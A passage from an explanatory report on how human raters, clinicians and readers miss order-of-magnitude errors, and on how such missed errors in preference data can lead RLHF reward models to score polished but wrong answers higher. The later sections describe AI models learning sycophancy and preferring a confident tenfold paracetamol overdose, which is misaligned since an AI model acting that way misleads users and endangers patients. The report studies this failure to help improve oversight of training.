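The researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, but the crowd workers marked the fewest there. Even if every error they marked was real, the workers caught only about 9 per cent of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with 57 per cent in cautious ones.

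Those percentages are rough. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' rates comes from about 60 answers at most and perhaps a dozen errors. The crowd's figures combine several workers' marks, so one worker may have spotted an error that the majority missed. The researchers may also have been stricter about what counts as an error, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was so much wider for authoritative answers than for cautious ones.

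Hosking and colleagues did not count wrong quantities separately from other factual errors. A confident tone could plausibly hide a wrong dose as easily as a wrong name. A tenfold error might be easier to catch than a typical factual error if the correct figure is common knowledge. Otherwise, the rater has to look it up, and this experiment suggests that crowd workers often don't, even when instructed to.

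Workers' judgements of accuracy also depended on their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Similarly, the good impression made by a polished answer could make a wrong figure seem more believable. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a more recent study, supports this, reporting that fluent writing and the way an answer cites its sources can hide factual mistakes from evaluators.

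Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may sound more assertive anyway. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison that had gone through full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treated this as preliminary evidence about the effect of RLHF, since the models differed in other ways too. Later experiments have tested more directly whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They have also found that when a rater's choice is swapped for another, the rater sometimes accepts the new one as their own.

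### Doctors and nurses as checkers

Crowd workers are often in a hurry and rarely experts, so it would be natural to expect professionals to do better. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors could edit each of the 18 drafts before "sending" it. The researchers had made sure that four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

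- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty drafts written by an AI. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

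None of the four errors was a wrong quantity. In the two missed emergencies, the draft was wrong mainly because of what it left out, so the doctor had to think of a diagnosis that wasn't on the page, whereas a tenfold dose would have been visible. Most of the doctors missed the misspelled medicine, which is the error most like a slipped decimal because both can be a single wrong character in an otherwise sensible text. But readers routinely understand misspelled words, and some of the doctors may have read the name they expected. A reader can't correct an extra zero that way without knowing the right dose.

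Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted errors. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful, a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Magnitude errors are much rarer in real AI answers than mistakes were in these drafts, so raters could become even less watchful.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers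 had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, it was about 28 points on each.

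The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that difference may not be automation bias. Doctors given flawed advice also lacked the correct advice that the other group received, so one who spotted and ignored every planted error might still have scored lower than a colleague who had it. The trial shows that doctors made worse diagnoses with wrong advice than with correct advice, even though they were trained to be sceptical, but it doesn't show how far the wrong advice misled them.

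The drop was much larger in an experiment on reading mammograms, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

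Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested code was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Both groups could see the scans and were trained to judge them, but a wrong code still led them to misjudge most of the scans. A rater who sees "3,000 mg" before working out the dose may be influenced in the same way. Working out the dose first would give the rater an independent figure to compare with the answer, but an ordinary rating task doesn't require it.

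At Lausanne University Hospital, a second person must independently check every opioid dose before staff in the geriatric department give it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) watched 172 nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors there work in pairs to prepare morphine for a mannequin. Only 41 of the 86 pairs (48 per cent) checked the dosage during the double-check, although they checked it more often than any other item. The typical pair completed just one of the seven parts of the procedure, even though two assessors were in the room and the staff knew they were in a training session.

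Even so, 95 per cent of the pairs drew up the correct volume, which was 0.3 mL of a 10 mg/mL solution for a prescribed dose of 3 mg. Skipping the check therefore did little damage in this exercise, and in daily work the check must often seem like a waste of time. People who have rarely seen a check reveal a mistake may be the most likely to skip it.

The exercise also included a possible tenfold error. The prescribed solution was missing from the medicine cabinet, which held an oral solution of 1 mg per millilitre and an injectable solution of 10 mg per millilitre. Anyone who drew up 0.3 mL of the weaker solution would have given the patient 0.3 mg, a tenth of the prescribed dose. Forty-seven pairs (55 per cent) noticed that the drug was wrong. But Hannou and colleagues gave a single score for both substitutes, and the injectable one was the right strength in the wrong form, so the 55 per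 cent is not a detection rate for tenfold errors. It does show that nearly half of the pairs failed to check the label closely enough against the prescription.

### What an error costs once someone has seen it

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares the marks that a human and five AI models gave to physics answers. On 13 short numerical questions, the human gave GPT-3.5's answers zero, while all five AI models gave them full marks. The answers had suitable units and proper scientific notation, but many were wrong by an order of magnitude or skipped a unit conversion. All five models still gave some answers full marks when they were given the correct solution.

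The 13 questions were chosen because the human gave zero and the models disagreed, so a question where the human also missed an error would not be on the list. The study therefore can't tell us how often people catch such errors, or establish that they do better than automated judges. It does show that a person can fully reject a wrong figure when the figure is all that is being marked, since each question was worth a single mark. A chat answer usually contains other material, and a rater may let that make up for a wrong figure.

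It is less clear how much people's penalties depend on the kind of error. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI tool that drew diagrams. The researchers made it fail on 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the tasks, and some people saw it fail on easy tasks while others saw it fail on hard ones. One might expect failures on easy tasks to reduce reliance more, because they look more foolish and suggest that the tool can't be trusted with anything.

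People used the tool less as its failures became more frequent, but failures on easy tasks did not reduce its use significantly more than failures on hard ones. The researchers could have missed a small difference, and deciding whether to keep using a tool is a different task from comparing two answers. If raters judging figures also respond mainly to the number of errors, an answer with one absurd dose could lose less credit than an answer with three trivial slips.

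## Recorded errors in hospitals, publishing and government

Hospitals have recorded tenfold dose errors for decades. Unlike most experiments, these records involve real mistakes, people checking for them as part of their ordinary jobs, and the risk that a missed error could injure a patient. Wrong figures in books, journals and government announcements are less thoroughly documented, but the people who find them often explain how. Neither kind of record includes errors that nobody noticed, so the records are better evidence of how people catch wrong figures than of how often they do.

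### Why the evidence comes mainly from children

Doctors usually have to calculate a child's dose, while adults often get a standard one, so there are more chances for error with children. According to the University of Virginia (2015), the pharmacist Timothy Lesar reviewed 200 medication orders involving dose calculations at a 631-bed teaching hospital. He found 4.94 errors per 1,000 patient days among children and 0.13 among adults, a ratio of 38 to 1. The rates are per patient day, not per calculation, so the ratio doesn't compare how accurately staff calculated doses for the two groups. Misplaced decimal points were the most frequent kind of serious error.

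Standard doses also make errors easier to notice. A nurse who always gives adults one tablet of a drug will be surprised by an order for ten. But children in one hospital may need doses of the same drug that differ by more than a factor of ten, so a tenfold error can produce a dose that would be right for another child, and nobody can recognize the error without knowing the child's weight. At 15 mg per kilogram, 300 mg of paracetamol is correct for a 20 kg child but a tenfold overdose for a 2 kg newborn.

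Children's doses are also very small. In HealthDay's *Drug Errors Common in Kids* (2002), the Toronto paediatrician Gideon Koren explains that a child may need only a fraction of a milligram, which makes it easy to confuse units and decimal places. A dose ten times too large is still tiny and may look plausible. A rater judging an AI answer about a child's medicine faces the same difficulty, and may not know the child's weight if the person asking left it out.

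### Three counts of tenfold errors

The best-known series is Doherty and Donnell's *Tenfold medication errors* (2012), which reviewed five years of voluntary incident reports from staff at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Of 6,643 reports about medication, 252 described a tenfold error, or roughly one a week. Morphine came up most often. According to a summary of the series in Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021), almost 30 per cent of the errors would have given the child far too little. An underdose is less alarming than an overdose, but a tenth of the intended antibiotic dose may leave a child with a serious infection largely untreated.

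Staff made these errors by miscalculating doses, misplacing decimal points, and adding or dropping zeros. They also mistyped rates into infusion pumps, some of which had the keys for zero, the decimal point and "confirm" close together. More than a third of the errors arose while staff were giving the drug, when it was too late for a pharmacist to stop them.

Software can also cause such errors. Patient Safety Solutions describes a software upgrade in 2021 that made the system at several Australian hospitals repeat the last digit of doses, turning 17 mg into 177 mg, an increase of slightly more than tenfold.

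Two other series allow a rough comparison. Koren and his colleagues counted errors of tenfold or more at the same Toronto hospital over seven months in 2000. For *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, Tse and Tuthill (2020) asked paediatricians and hospital pharmacists across the country to report such errors every month for two years.

| Series | Tenfold errors recorded | Caught before reaching the child | Share caught |
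|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, April to November 2000 (HealthDay) | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Toronto, five years (Doherty and Donnell) | 252 | 123 | 49% |
| Wales, 2017 to 2019 (Tse and Tuthill) | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Most of the tenfold errors that nobody intercepted did no recorded harm. In the larger Toronto series, 22 reports described harm to the patient, about one for every six such errors. In Wales, 5 of the 20 children who received a wrong dose were harmed. One needed intensive care, and all five recovered. The potential for harm was much greater, since Koren's group judged that 6 of the 20 errors it studied carried a risk of death.

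Accounts of the larger Toronto series differ on who caught the errors. The US government's patient safety website says pharmacists intercepted nearly half of them, while Patient Safety Solutions says pharmacists and nurses caught most of them, with occasional help from doctors, patients and families. U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm* quotes Doherty and Donnell as calling pharmacists "the most frequent intercepters and reporters" of these errors. Because pharmacists also filed the most reports, the errors they caught were probably more likely to be recorded than those nurses caught.

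### Why the share caught is not a detection rate

The table shows that trained staff caught between half and three quarters of the tenfold errors that were noticed and reported. Their detection rate for all tenfold errors could be much lower, because the table leaves out those that nobody noticed or reported. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 tenfold errors. Staff catch 100 before the patient gets the drug, notice another 100 afterwards and never notice the other 800. If they report every error they notice, they will have caught half of the reported errors in time but only a tenth of the total.

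Koren's group measured part of this gap. In the emergency department, staff had reported one large dose error for every 13,000 patients. When the researchers audited patients' charts, they found one for every 766, 17 times as many.

Reports can also leave out errors that staff caught. Lesar, by then director of pharmacy at Albany Medical Center, said in Drug Topics' *Tenfold errors can lead to tragedy* (2006) that his hospital dealt with potential tenfold errors every day, sometimes twice a day, and that its layers of review caught most of them. One a day would make more than 1,800 in five years, compared with the 252 in Toronto. The hospitals treat different patients, and Lesar was giving an impression rather than a count, but the difference suggests that staff correct many errors without reporting them. The true share caught could therefore be higher or lower than the share in the table.

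Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by looking for the errors themselves. For *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, they reviewed 1,762 chemotherapy orders for 181 children in Mexico City. They recalculated each dose from the child's weight or body surface area and counted it as wrong if it differed from their result by more than 10 per cent. They found errors in 298 orders, nearly all of them wrong doses. Hospital staff had intercepted 11 of the 298, or 3.7 per cent.

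That figure is much lower than the shares in the table, partly because the denominator includes errors that nobody at the hospital had noticed. The errors were also much smaller. About three quarters of the wrong doses that doctors prescribed were off by between 10 and 25 per cent, and none was off by a factor of ten or more. The largest, caused by a missing decimal point, was 8.5 times too high. The 3.7 per cent is good evidence that people rarely catch modest dose errors, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a tenfold one.

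The hospital's procedure required little checking of the calculations. A doctor wrote each order by hand, nurses copied it three times, and the outside company that mixed the drugs copied it once more. A person can copy a number accurately without considering whether it is right. Of the 11 errors caught, nine were found at the first copying, so later readers caught very few.

The researchers judged that errors might have contributed to the deaths of two children, one of whom had received about 60 per cent too much cyclophosphamide, a log error of only 0.2. In the Welsh series, by contrast, 15 of the 20 children who received a tenfold error came to no harm. A rating scheme based purely on the size of errors would penalise those 15 errors more heavily than the cyclophosphamide overdose.

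### Checks that compare one wrong figure with another

A tenfold dosing error passed through every stage of a hospital's checks, according to *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by HSIB, which at the time investigated safety incidents in the English health service. A four-year-old girl weighing 15.2 kg needed the blood thinner dalteparin, at a recommended dose of 100 units per kilogram. The doctor correctly worked out 1,520 units and rounded it to 1,500. But the doctor did not make the manual change to the dose that the electronic prescribing system needed, and the prescription went through as 15,000 units.

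Other staff then approved the prescription, dispensed the drug, checked it and gave it to her. She received the tenfold dose five times over one weekend. A later scan showed a new bleed in her brain.

HSIB distinguishes between two tasks that hospital staff tend to call by the same name. One is confirming that the drug in the syringe matches the prescription, and the other is verifying that the prescription itself is appropriate by comparing it with an outside standard. A nurse who found 15,000 units both on the screen and in the syringe would have matched them correctly, but to find the error, the nurse would have had to multiply 100 by 15.2, which gives 1,520.

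Raters can make the same mistake with an AI answer that shows its working. Suppose an answer gives the paracetamol dose as 150 mg per kilogram and multiplies it by 20 to get 3,000 mg. The multiplication is right, so a rater who checks only for consistency will approve the answer, and may feel more confident for having checked. The error is in the figure of 150 mg per kilogram, which the rater would have to look up.

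Small numbers and tired staff also make matching harder. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, studied reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Over two years, staff filed 601 reports of medication errors, 21 of which involved giving a baby a drug at the wrong infusion rate. Decimal errors caused six of the 21, three made when ordering the drug and three when programming the pump. Five produced ten times the intended rate and the sixth produced a tenth of it. In one case, a doctor prescribed norepinephrine at 0.03 mL an hour and staff set the pump to 0.3, which has the same leading digit.

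Only one of the 21 incidents was a near miss. The other 20 reached the patient or the records before anyone noticed. Nine reports mentioned that staff had failed to double-check the rate, and eight mentioned a heavy workload. We can't tell from these figures how many errors double-checks prevented, because a successful check may leave no report. Kuitunen and colleagues later tested pump software that warns of unusual doses, which, like a calculator, is a checking tool.

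Hospitals have long relied on a second person to catch errors that the first one misses. But *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) summarises a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking when staff give drugs. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define an independent double-check or examine whether staff had carried one out.

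That second gap matters because double-checks are done in very different ways. In an independent check, each person works without knowing the other's answer. In what HSIB calls a primed check, the two work together or one suggests what the other should find. If a colleague says "that's 15,000 units, isn't it?", the second person is likely to look for 15,000. Staff may also skip most of the procedure, as many of the Lausanne pairs did when preparing morphine for a mannequin. The review therefore doesn't establish whether a careful, independent check works, and it gives little reason to assume that adding a second person is enough.

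Machado and colleagues' own data, from two intensive care units in Rio de Janeiro, look more favourable. Nurses missed antibiotic doses on 4.2 per cent of the prescriptions they double-checked and 14.1 per cent of those they did not. But the better-organised shifts may have both checked more and missed less, and a missed dose is a different problem from a wrong figure. The paper also describes the result as a 30 per cent reduction, but the checked group's rate was 30 per cent of the other group's, which is a 70 per cent reduction.

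For AI ratings, the equivalent of a second check is to have several people judge the same pair of answers. If they all judge by clarity and none looks up the dose, they may all choose the wrong answer, and their agreement would make a bad label look reliable.

### How pharmacists find a wrong dose

*Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* (Alghamdi, Khawagi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Saudi Arabia, describes how pharmacists caught errors in children's prescriptions. Trained pharmacists reviewed 545 prescriptions at one clinic between March and May 2025. They found 145 errors in 142 prescriptions, and 99 of those errors were wrong doses. For each error, they wrote a short note explaining how they had found it.

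In most of the notes, pharmacists described looking something up. They compared the dose, its timing and the length of treatment with a standard reference such as the *British National Formulary for Children*. To check doses, they most often described recalculating from the child's weight and seeing whether the result fell within the recommended range. One pharmacist found that 8 mL of a medicine, which doesn't look wrong on its own, was too little because the reference gave 7.5 mg per kilogram every eight hours.

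The pharmacists also used clinical judgement, which, according to the study, was their main way of identifying potential errors. Experience probably helped them decide which prescriptions to look at more closely. But a pharmacist who suspects an error can confirm it or rule it out in a minute or two with a reference book and the child's weight. The BeNEDect checkers weren't allowed to search the internet, so they had to decide on suspicion alone.

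Nobody had recorded a weight for about a fifth of the children. Pharmacists found errors in 17 per cent of those children's prescriptions, compared with 28 per cent of the prescriptions that came with a weight. The pharmacists may have missed some errors because they couldn't recalculate a dose without the weight, since doctors are unlikely to have prescribed more accurately for children they hadn't weighed. The evidence that pharmacists missed errors is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as how many medicines each child was taking.

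Alghamdi and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the prescribing errors were intercepted before they reached the patient. This figure isn't directly comparable with Toronto's 49 per cent or Mexico City's 3.7 per cent, because the three measure different things. In the Saudi study, the pharmacists who intercepted the errors also counted them, so an error they overlooked would usually not be counted at all. A few were discovered later, when a parent returned with a question or a pharmacist looked again. "After one month of dispensing, I discovered it was an overdose," one pharmacist wrote. The study doesn't give the sizes of the errors, so we can't tell how many were tenfold.

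Its description of the method is more useful for understanding raters than its interception rate. These pharmacists had references, a routine of checking every dose, and the authority to phone the doctor or refuse to dispense. A crowd worker with a minute and a half for two long answers has none of these, apart from whatever a quick web search turns up. A developer could provide some of them, but would have to pay for the extra time.

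### A limit for black plastic

In 2024, researchers from the American campaign group Toxic-Free Future and a university in Amsterdam published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, including kitchen utensils. They estimated that a person using contaminated utensils could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one chemical, BDE-209. To judge whether that was a lot, they compared it with a safety limit from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which is 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. They needed the limit for a 60 kg adult:

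7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day

The paper gave the limit as 42,000, so the estimated intake seemed to be 83 per cent of the limit when it was really about 8 per cent. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Chemosphere*, and news outlets around the world advised readers to throw out their black spatulas. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, found the error by redoing the multiplication. The researchers published a correction and said the mistake did not affect their overall conclusion.

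A reader could have caught this error without knowing any chemistry, because the paper gave both numbers in the multiplication. But 42,000 doesn't look wrong to someone who has no idea what the limit should be, and a reader who expects a paper to report a possible danger has little reason to recalculate a figure that supports it. The same could happen when an AI answer contains a wrong figure that supports its main point.

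### A town's water supply

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, contained a thousandfold error about water. Google had planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, with about 88,000 residents. The book put the data centre's planned water use at 169 litres a second and said this could be more than a thousand times what the population of Cerrillos consumed.

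In late 2025, the blogger Andy Masley noticed that the comparison implied an impossibly small amount of water for each resident. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. 169 litres a second is about 5.3 billion litres a year.
2. If that is a thousand times what the residents use, they use about 5.3 million litres a year between them.
3. Divided among 88,000 people and 365 days, that is about 0.17 litres each a day.

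The figures implied that each resident used less than a glass of water a day, which is too little for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing a toilet. The error came from confusing litres with cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so reading cubic metres as litres makes a water supply look a thousand times too small. With the units corrected, residents use about 170 litres each a day, an ordinary amount for a city, and the data centre's planned use is roughly the same as the residents' total rather than a thousand times as much. Hao later acknowledged the error.

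Masley's check exposed the wrong unit because dividing by the population turned a quantity few people can picture into an amount of water per person, and readers already know roughly how much a person needs. Redoing the multiplication, as Schwarcz did, would not have exposed the error. That familiarity also made the benefit much larger than in the budget experiments, where showing costs per person helped modestly. The method helps less with unfamiliar quantities such as doses in micrograms.

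### An $8 billion contract

In February 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, published a list of federal contracts it had cancelled and the savings it claimed from each. The largest entry was a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, listed at $8 billion. *The New York Times* checked the federal procurement database and reported that the contract's value was $8 million. DOGE's figure was a thousand times too high, and the entry made up about half of the roughly $16 billion in savings DOGE had itemised.

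A careful reader could have suspected the figure from context. The contract was for support services to an office dealing with diversity and civil rights, and $8 billion was close to the annual budget of the whole immigration agency. But readers had to know or look up that budget to see the problem. To anyone who treats "million" and "billion" as neighbouring steps, as many participants did in the number-line experiments, an $8 billion contract may just have seemed large.

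The federal database had once listed the contract at $8 billion, but officials corrected the entry in January, before DOGE published its list. Anyone who checked DOGE's figure against the old entry would have found a match, just as the dalteparin in the syringe matched the prescription. Raters who check an AI answer against a web page also risk accepting a wrong figure if the page is out of date or the model took its figure from there.

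These three errors are well known because somebody caught them, so we can't use them to estimate how many others are still in print. Unlike most raters, the people who caught them could choose a claim that interested them, investigate it for as long as they liked, and expect attention if they were right. Many other people had read the same figures without objecting, including reviewers and editors whose job was to look for mistakes. A pair of AI answers may have only one reader before it becomes training data, and if that reader misses a wrong figure, nobody else is likely to report it.

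## What preference learning does with errors that raters miss or under-weight

A mistaken choice that nobody reports goes into the training data along with the correct ones. The combined effect of these mistakes on a reward model depends on how often raters miss wrong figures and which answer they pick when they do. The formula behind most reward models can be used to calculate this effect, at least in a simplified case.

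### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common way to train reward models, turns the gap between two answers' scores, r, into a chance of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives an answer a 73 per cent chance, 2 points 88 per cent and 3 points 95 per cent. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

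Training works backwards, from raters' choices to the scores that best explain them. Suppose many raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer wins a share P of the comparisons. Let g be the correct answer's lead in score, and let σ(g) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−g) be the win rate which that lead predicts. Training looks for the g that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −P ln σ(g) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(g))

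The slope of the loss is σ(g) − P, which reaches zero when the predicted win rate equals the actual one. Solving σ(g) = P gives the gap that the reward model learns:

g = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Another textbook, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), also describes training as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. Whether an answer is true affects its score only if it affects what raters choose.

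Real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of answers, so in practice P is an average over many similar pairs, and a reward model fits any one pair only roughly.

### What a reward model learns from imperfect raters

Take the paracetamol pair again, with a plain answer that gives the correct 300 mg and a polished one that gives 3,000 mg. Let d be the detection rate, and let w be the chance that a rater who misses the error picks the polished overdose for its style. Assume for now that a rater who detects the error always prefers the correct answer. The correct answer can then win in two ways. Either the rater notices the overdose, or the rater misses it but happens to like the plainer answer:

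P = d + (1 − d)(1 − w)

| Raters | d | w | P | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, no preference for polish | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Attentive, prefer polish | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hurried, prefer polish | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

The detection rate of 0.63 comes from the people who checked altered numbers in the BeNEDect passages, and the other values are only illustrations. With the hurried raters the gap is negative, so the reward model scores a tenfold overdose of paracetamol for a child higher than the correct dose. This happens because 70% of these raters missed the error, and most of those preferred the answer containing it for its headings.

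The sign flips when the correct answer wins less than half the time, which happens when (1 − d)w is greater than 0.5. Rearranged, the overdose scores higher if:

d < (w − 0.5) ÷ w

If 60 per cent of the raters who miss the error prefer the polished answer, the threshold detection rate is 17 per cent. If 80 per cent do, it is 37.5 per cent. It reaches its maximum of 50 per cent when all of them do, so under these assumptions raters who catch more than half of the errors will never reverse the sign.

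That reassurance assumes that every rater who notices the error picks the correct answer. Suppose instead that one in five raters who see the extra zero dismiss it as a typo and pick the polished answer. The attentive raters who prefer polish then choose the correct dose only 58 per cent of the time, and the gap falls from 0.87 to 0.31. The threshold for w = 0.8 rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent. Raters who wrongly suspect the correct figure would raise the threshold further.

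The style of the two answers matters just as much. If they are equally polished, w is 0.5 and the threshold is zero, so any detection puts the correct answer ahead. Even the hurried raters would then produce a gap of 0.62 in its favour. A reward model that saw enough such pairs could learn to prefer the right dose whatever the style, and would give its highest score to a polished answer with 300 mg. The danger is wrong figures that tend to appear in attractive answers. This was true of the authoritative answers that Hosking and colleagues collected, which had the most factual errors but the fewest marked by crowd workers.

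### How later training enlarges the gap

A gap of −0.24 looks harmless, but the last stage of training can enlarge its effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the standard formula for the ideal result. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by:

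e^(gap ÷ λ)

With λ = 0.1 and a gap of −0.24, training multiplies the odds of the overdose answer over the correct one by about 11. With a gap of 0.87, it multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the overdose answer by about 6,000. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the comparison shows why the sign of the gap matters more than its size.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but the first half of their argument holds for any bad behaviour. When training pushes only lightly towards high scores, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits raters' choices exactly, this average gap has the same sign as raters' average log odds, ln(P ÷ (1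 − P)), of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour over one that doesn't. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models, answers that agreed with the false belief scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

Averaging log odds gives heavy weight to magnitude errors that nearly everyone catches. Suppose the paracetamol question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Nine are polished answers that recommend an overdose, and each beats the correct answer 56 per cent of the time. The tenth recommends 300 grams and wins only 2 per cent of the time. Raters choose a wrong answer in slightly more than half of all comparisons, but the average log odds still favour the correct answer by 0.17. Light training would therefore make wrong answers rarer overall, but heavier training would make them more common again because each of the nine still scores higher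 than the correct answer.

### Adding more raters

Developers can ask several people to judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose five raters judge independently, each choosing the correct answer with probability P. The chance that at least three of them do so is:

10P³(1 − P)² + 5P⁴(1 − P) + P⁵

Voting magnifies whichever tendency the raters already have. For the attentive raters who prefer polish, it raises the share of correct labels from 0.70 to about 0.84 and the learned gap from 0.87 to 1.67. For the hurried raters, it lowers the share from 0.44 to about 0.39 and the gap from −0.24 to −0.45, so a developer would pay five times as much for worse labels.

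A developer can't tell which kind of rater it has from how often they agree. Two of the attentive raters would agree on about 58 per cent of these pairs. If raters noticed only 5 per cent of errors, and 95 per cent of those who missed one preferred the polished answer, they would pick the overdose nine times in ten, and any two of them would agree 82 per cent of the time. A quality check that rewarded agreement would therefore favour the inattentive raters.

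Raters are also rarely independent, since they often work for the same contractor under the same instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible effect with a standard correction from survey statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among raters of AI answers, so 0.1 is a guess. In their model, the correlation makes the average lean of the labels harder to measure and removes much of the benefit of hiring more people, but it doesn't change the lean itself.

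### Random and systematic label errors

Some wrong labels are accidents. If every rater clicks the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the answers, the attentive raters' win rate for the correct dose falls from 0.70 to 0.66 and the gap shrinks from 0.87 to 0.68. With enough data, the reward model still learns which answer is better, and it would do so at any rate of such misclicks below 50 per cent.

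*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a more general form of this result. If raters' noisy choices lean towards the truly better answer, then a reward model that predicts those choices well will, with high probability, also rank the answers correctly. Hurried raters who prefer polish don't meet that condition for the paracetamol pair. Their label errors are systematic, leaning the same way across raters, so collecting more of the same labels only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model.

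*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that learn to combine scores from several automated judges. The models performed reasonably well when 30 per cent of the simulated raters were erratic, but poorly when raters consistently scored too high or too low.

Dataset-wide estimates of label noise can hide the problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 per cent of the labels are wrong in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, and 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, an early set from Anthropic. It also stresses that noise isn't spread evenly, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

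Comparisons involving magnitude errors could be a small, badly labelled part of an otherwise clean dataset. In the earlier example, about 800 of 40,000 comparisons paired a wrong figure with a right one. If hurried raters mislabelled those 800 at the same rate as the paracetamol pair, they would get about 450 wrong, or 1.1 per cent of the dataset.

Even with good raters, having few examples of each kind of error is a problem. Those 800 pairs would cover medicines, budgets, beams and populations, with perhaps a handful on any one quantity. Suppose five of them concern children's paracetamol, and each is judged by one attentive rater who prefers polish. By the same voting arithmetic, there is about a 16 per cent chance that most of the five labels favour the overdose. The reward model can also learn from related pairs, but a correct label about a steel beam teaches it nothing about the right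 dose for a child.

### A spelling slip and an overdose

A plain comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, so it loses the severity of an error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this makes comparisons the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. They call this kind of feedback ordinal and distinguish it from cardinal feedback, which also records how much better one answer is.

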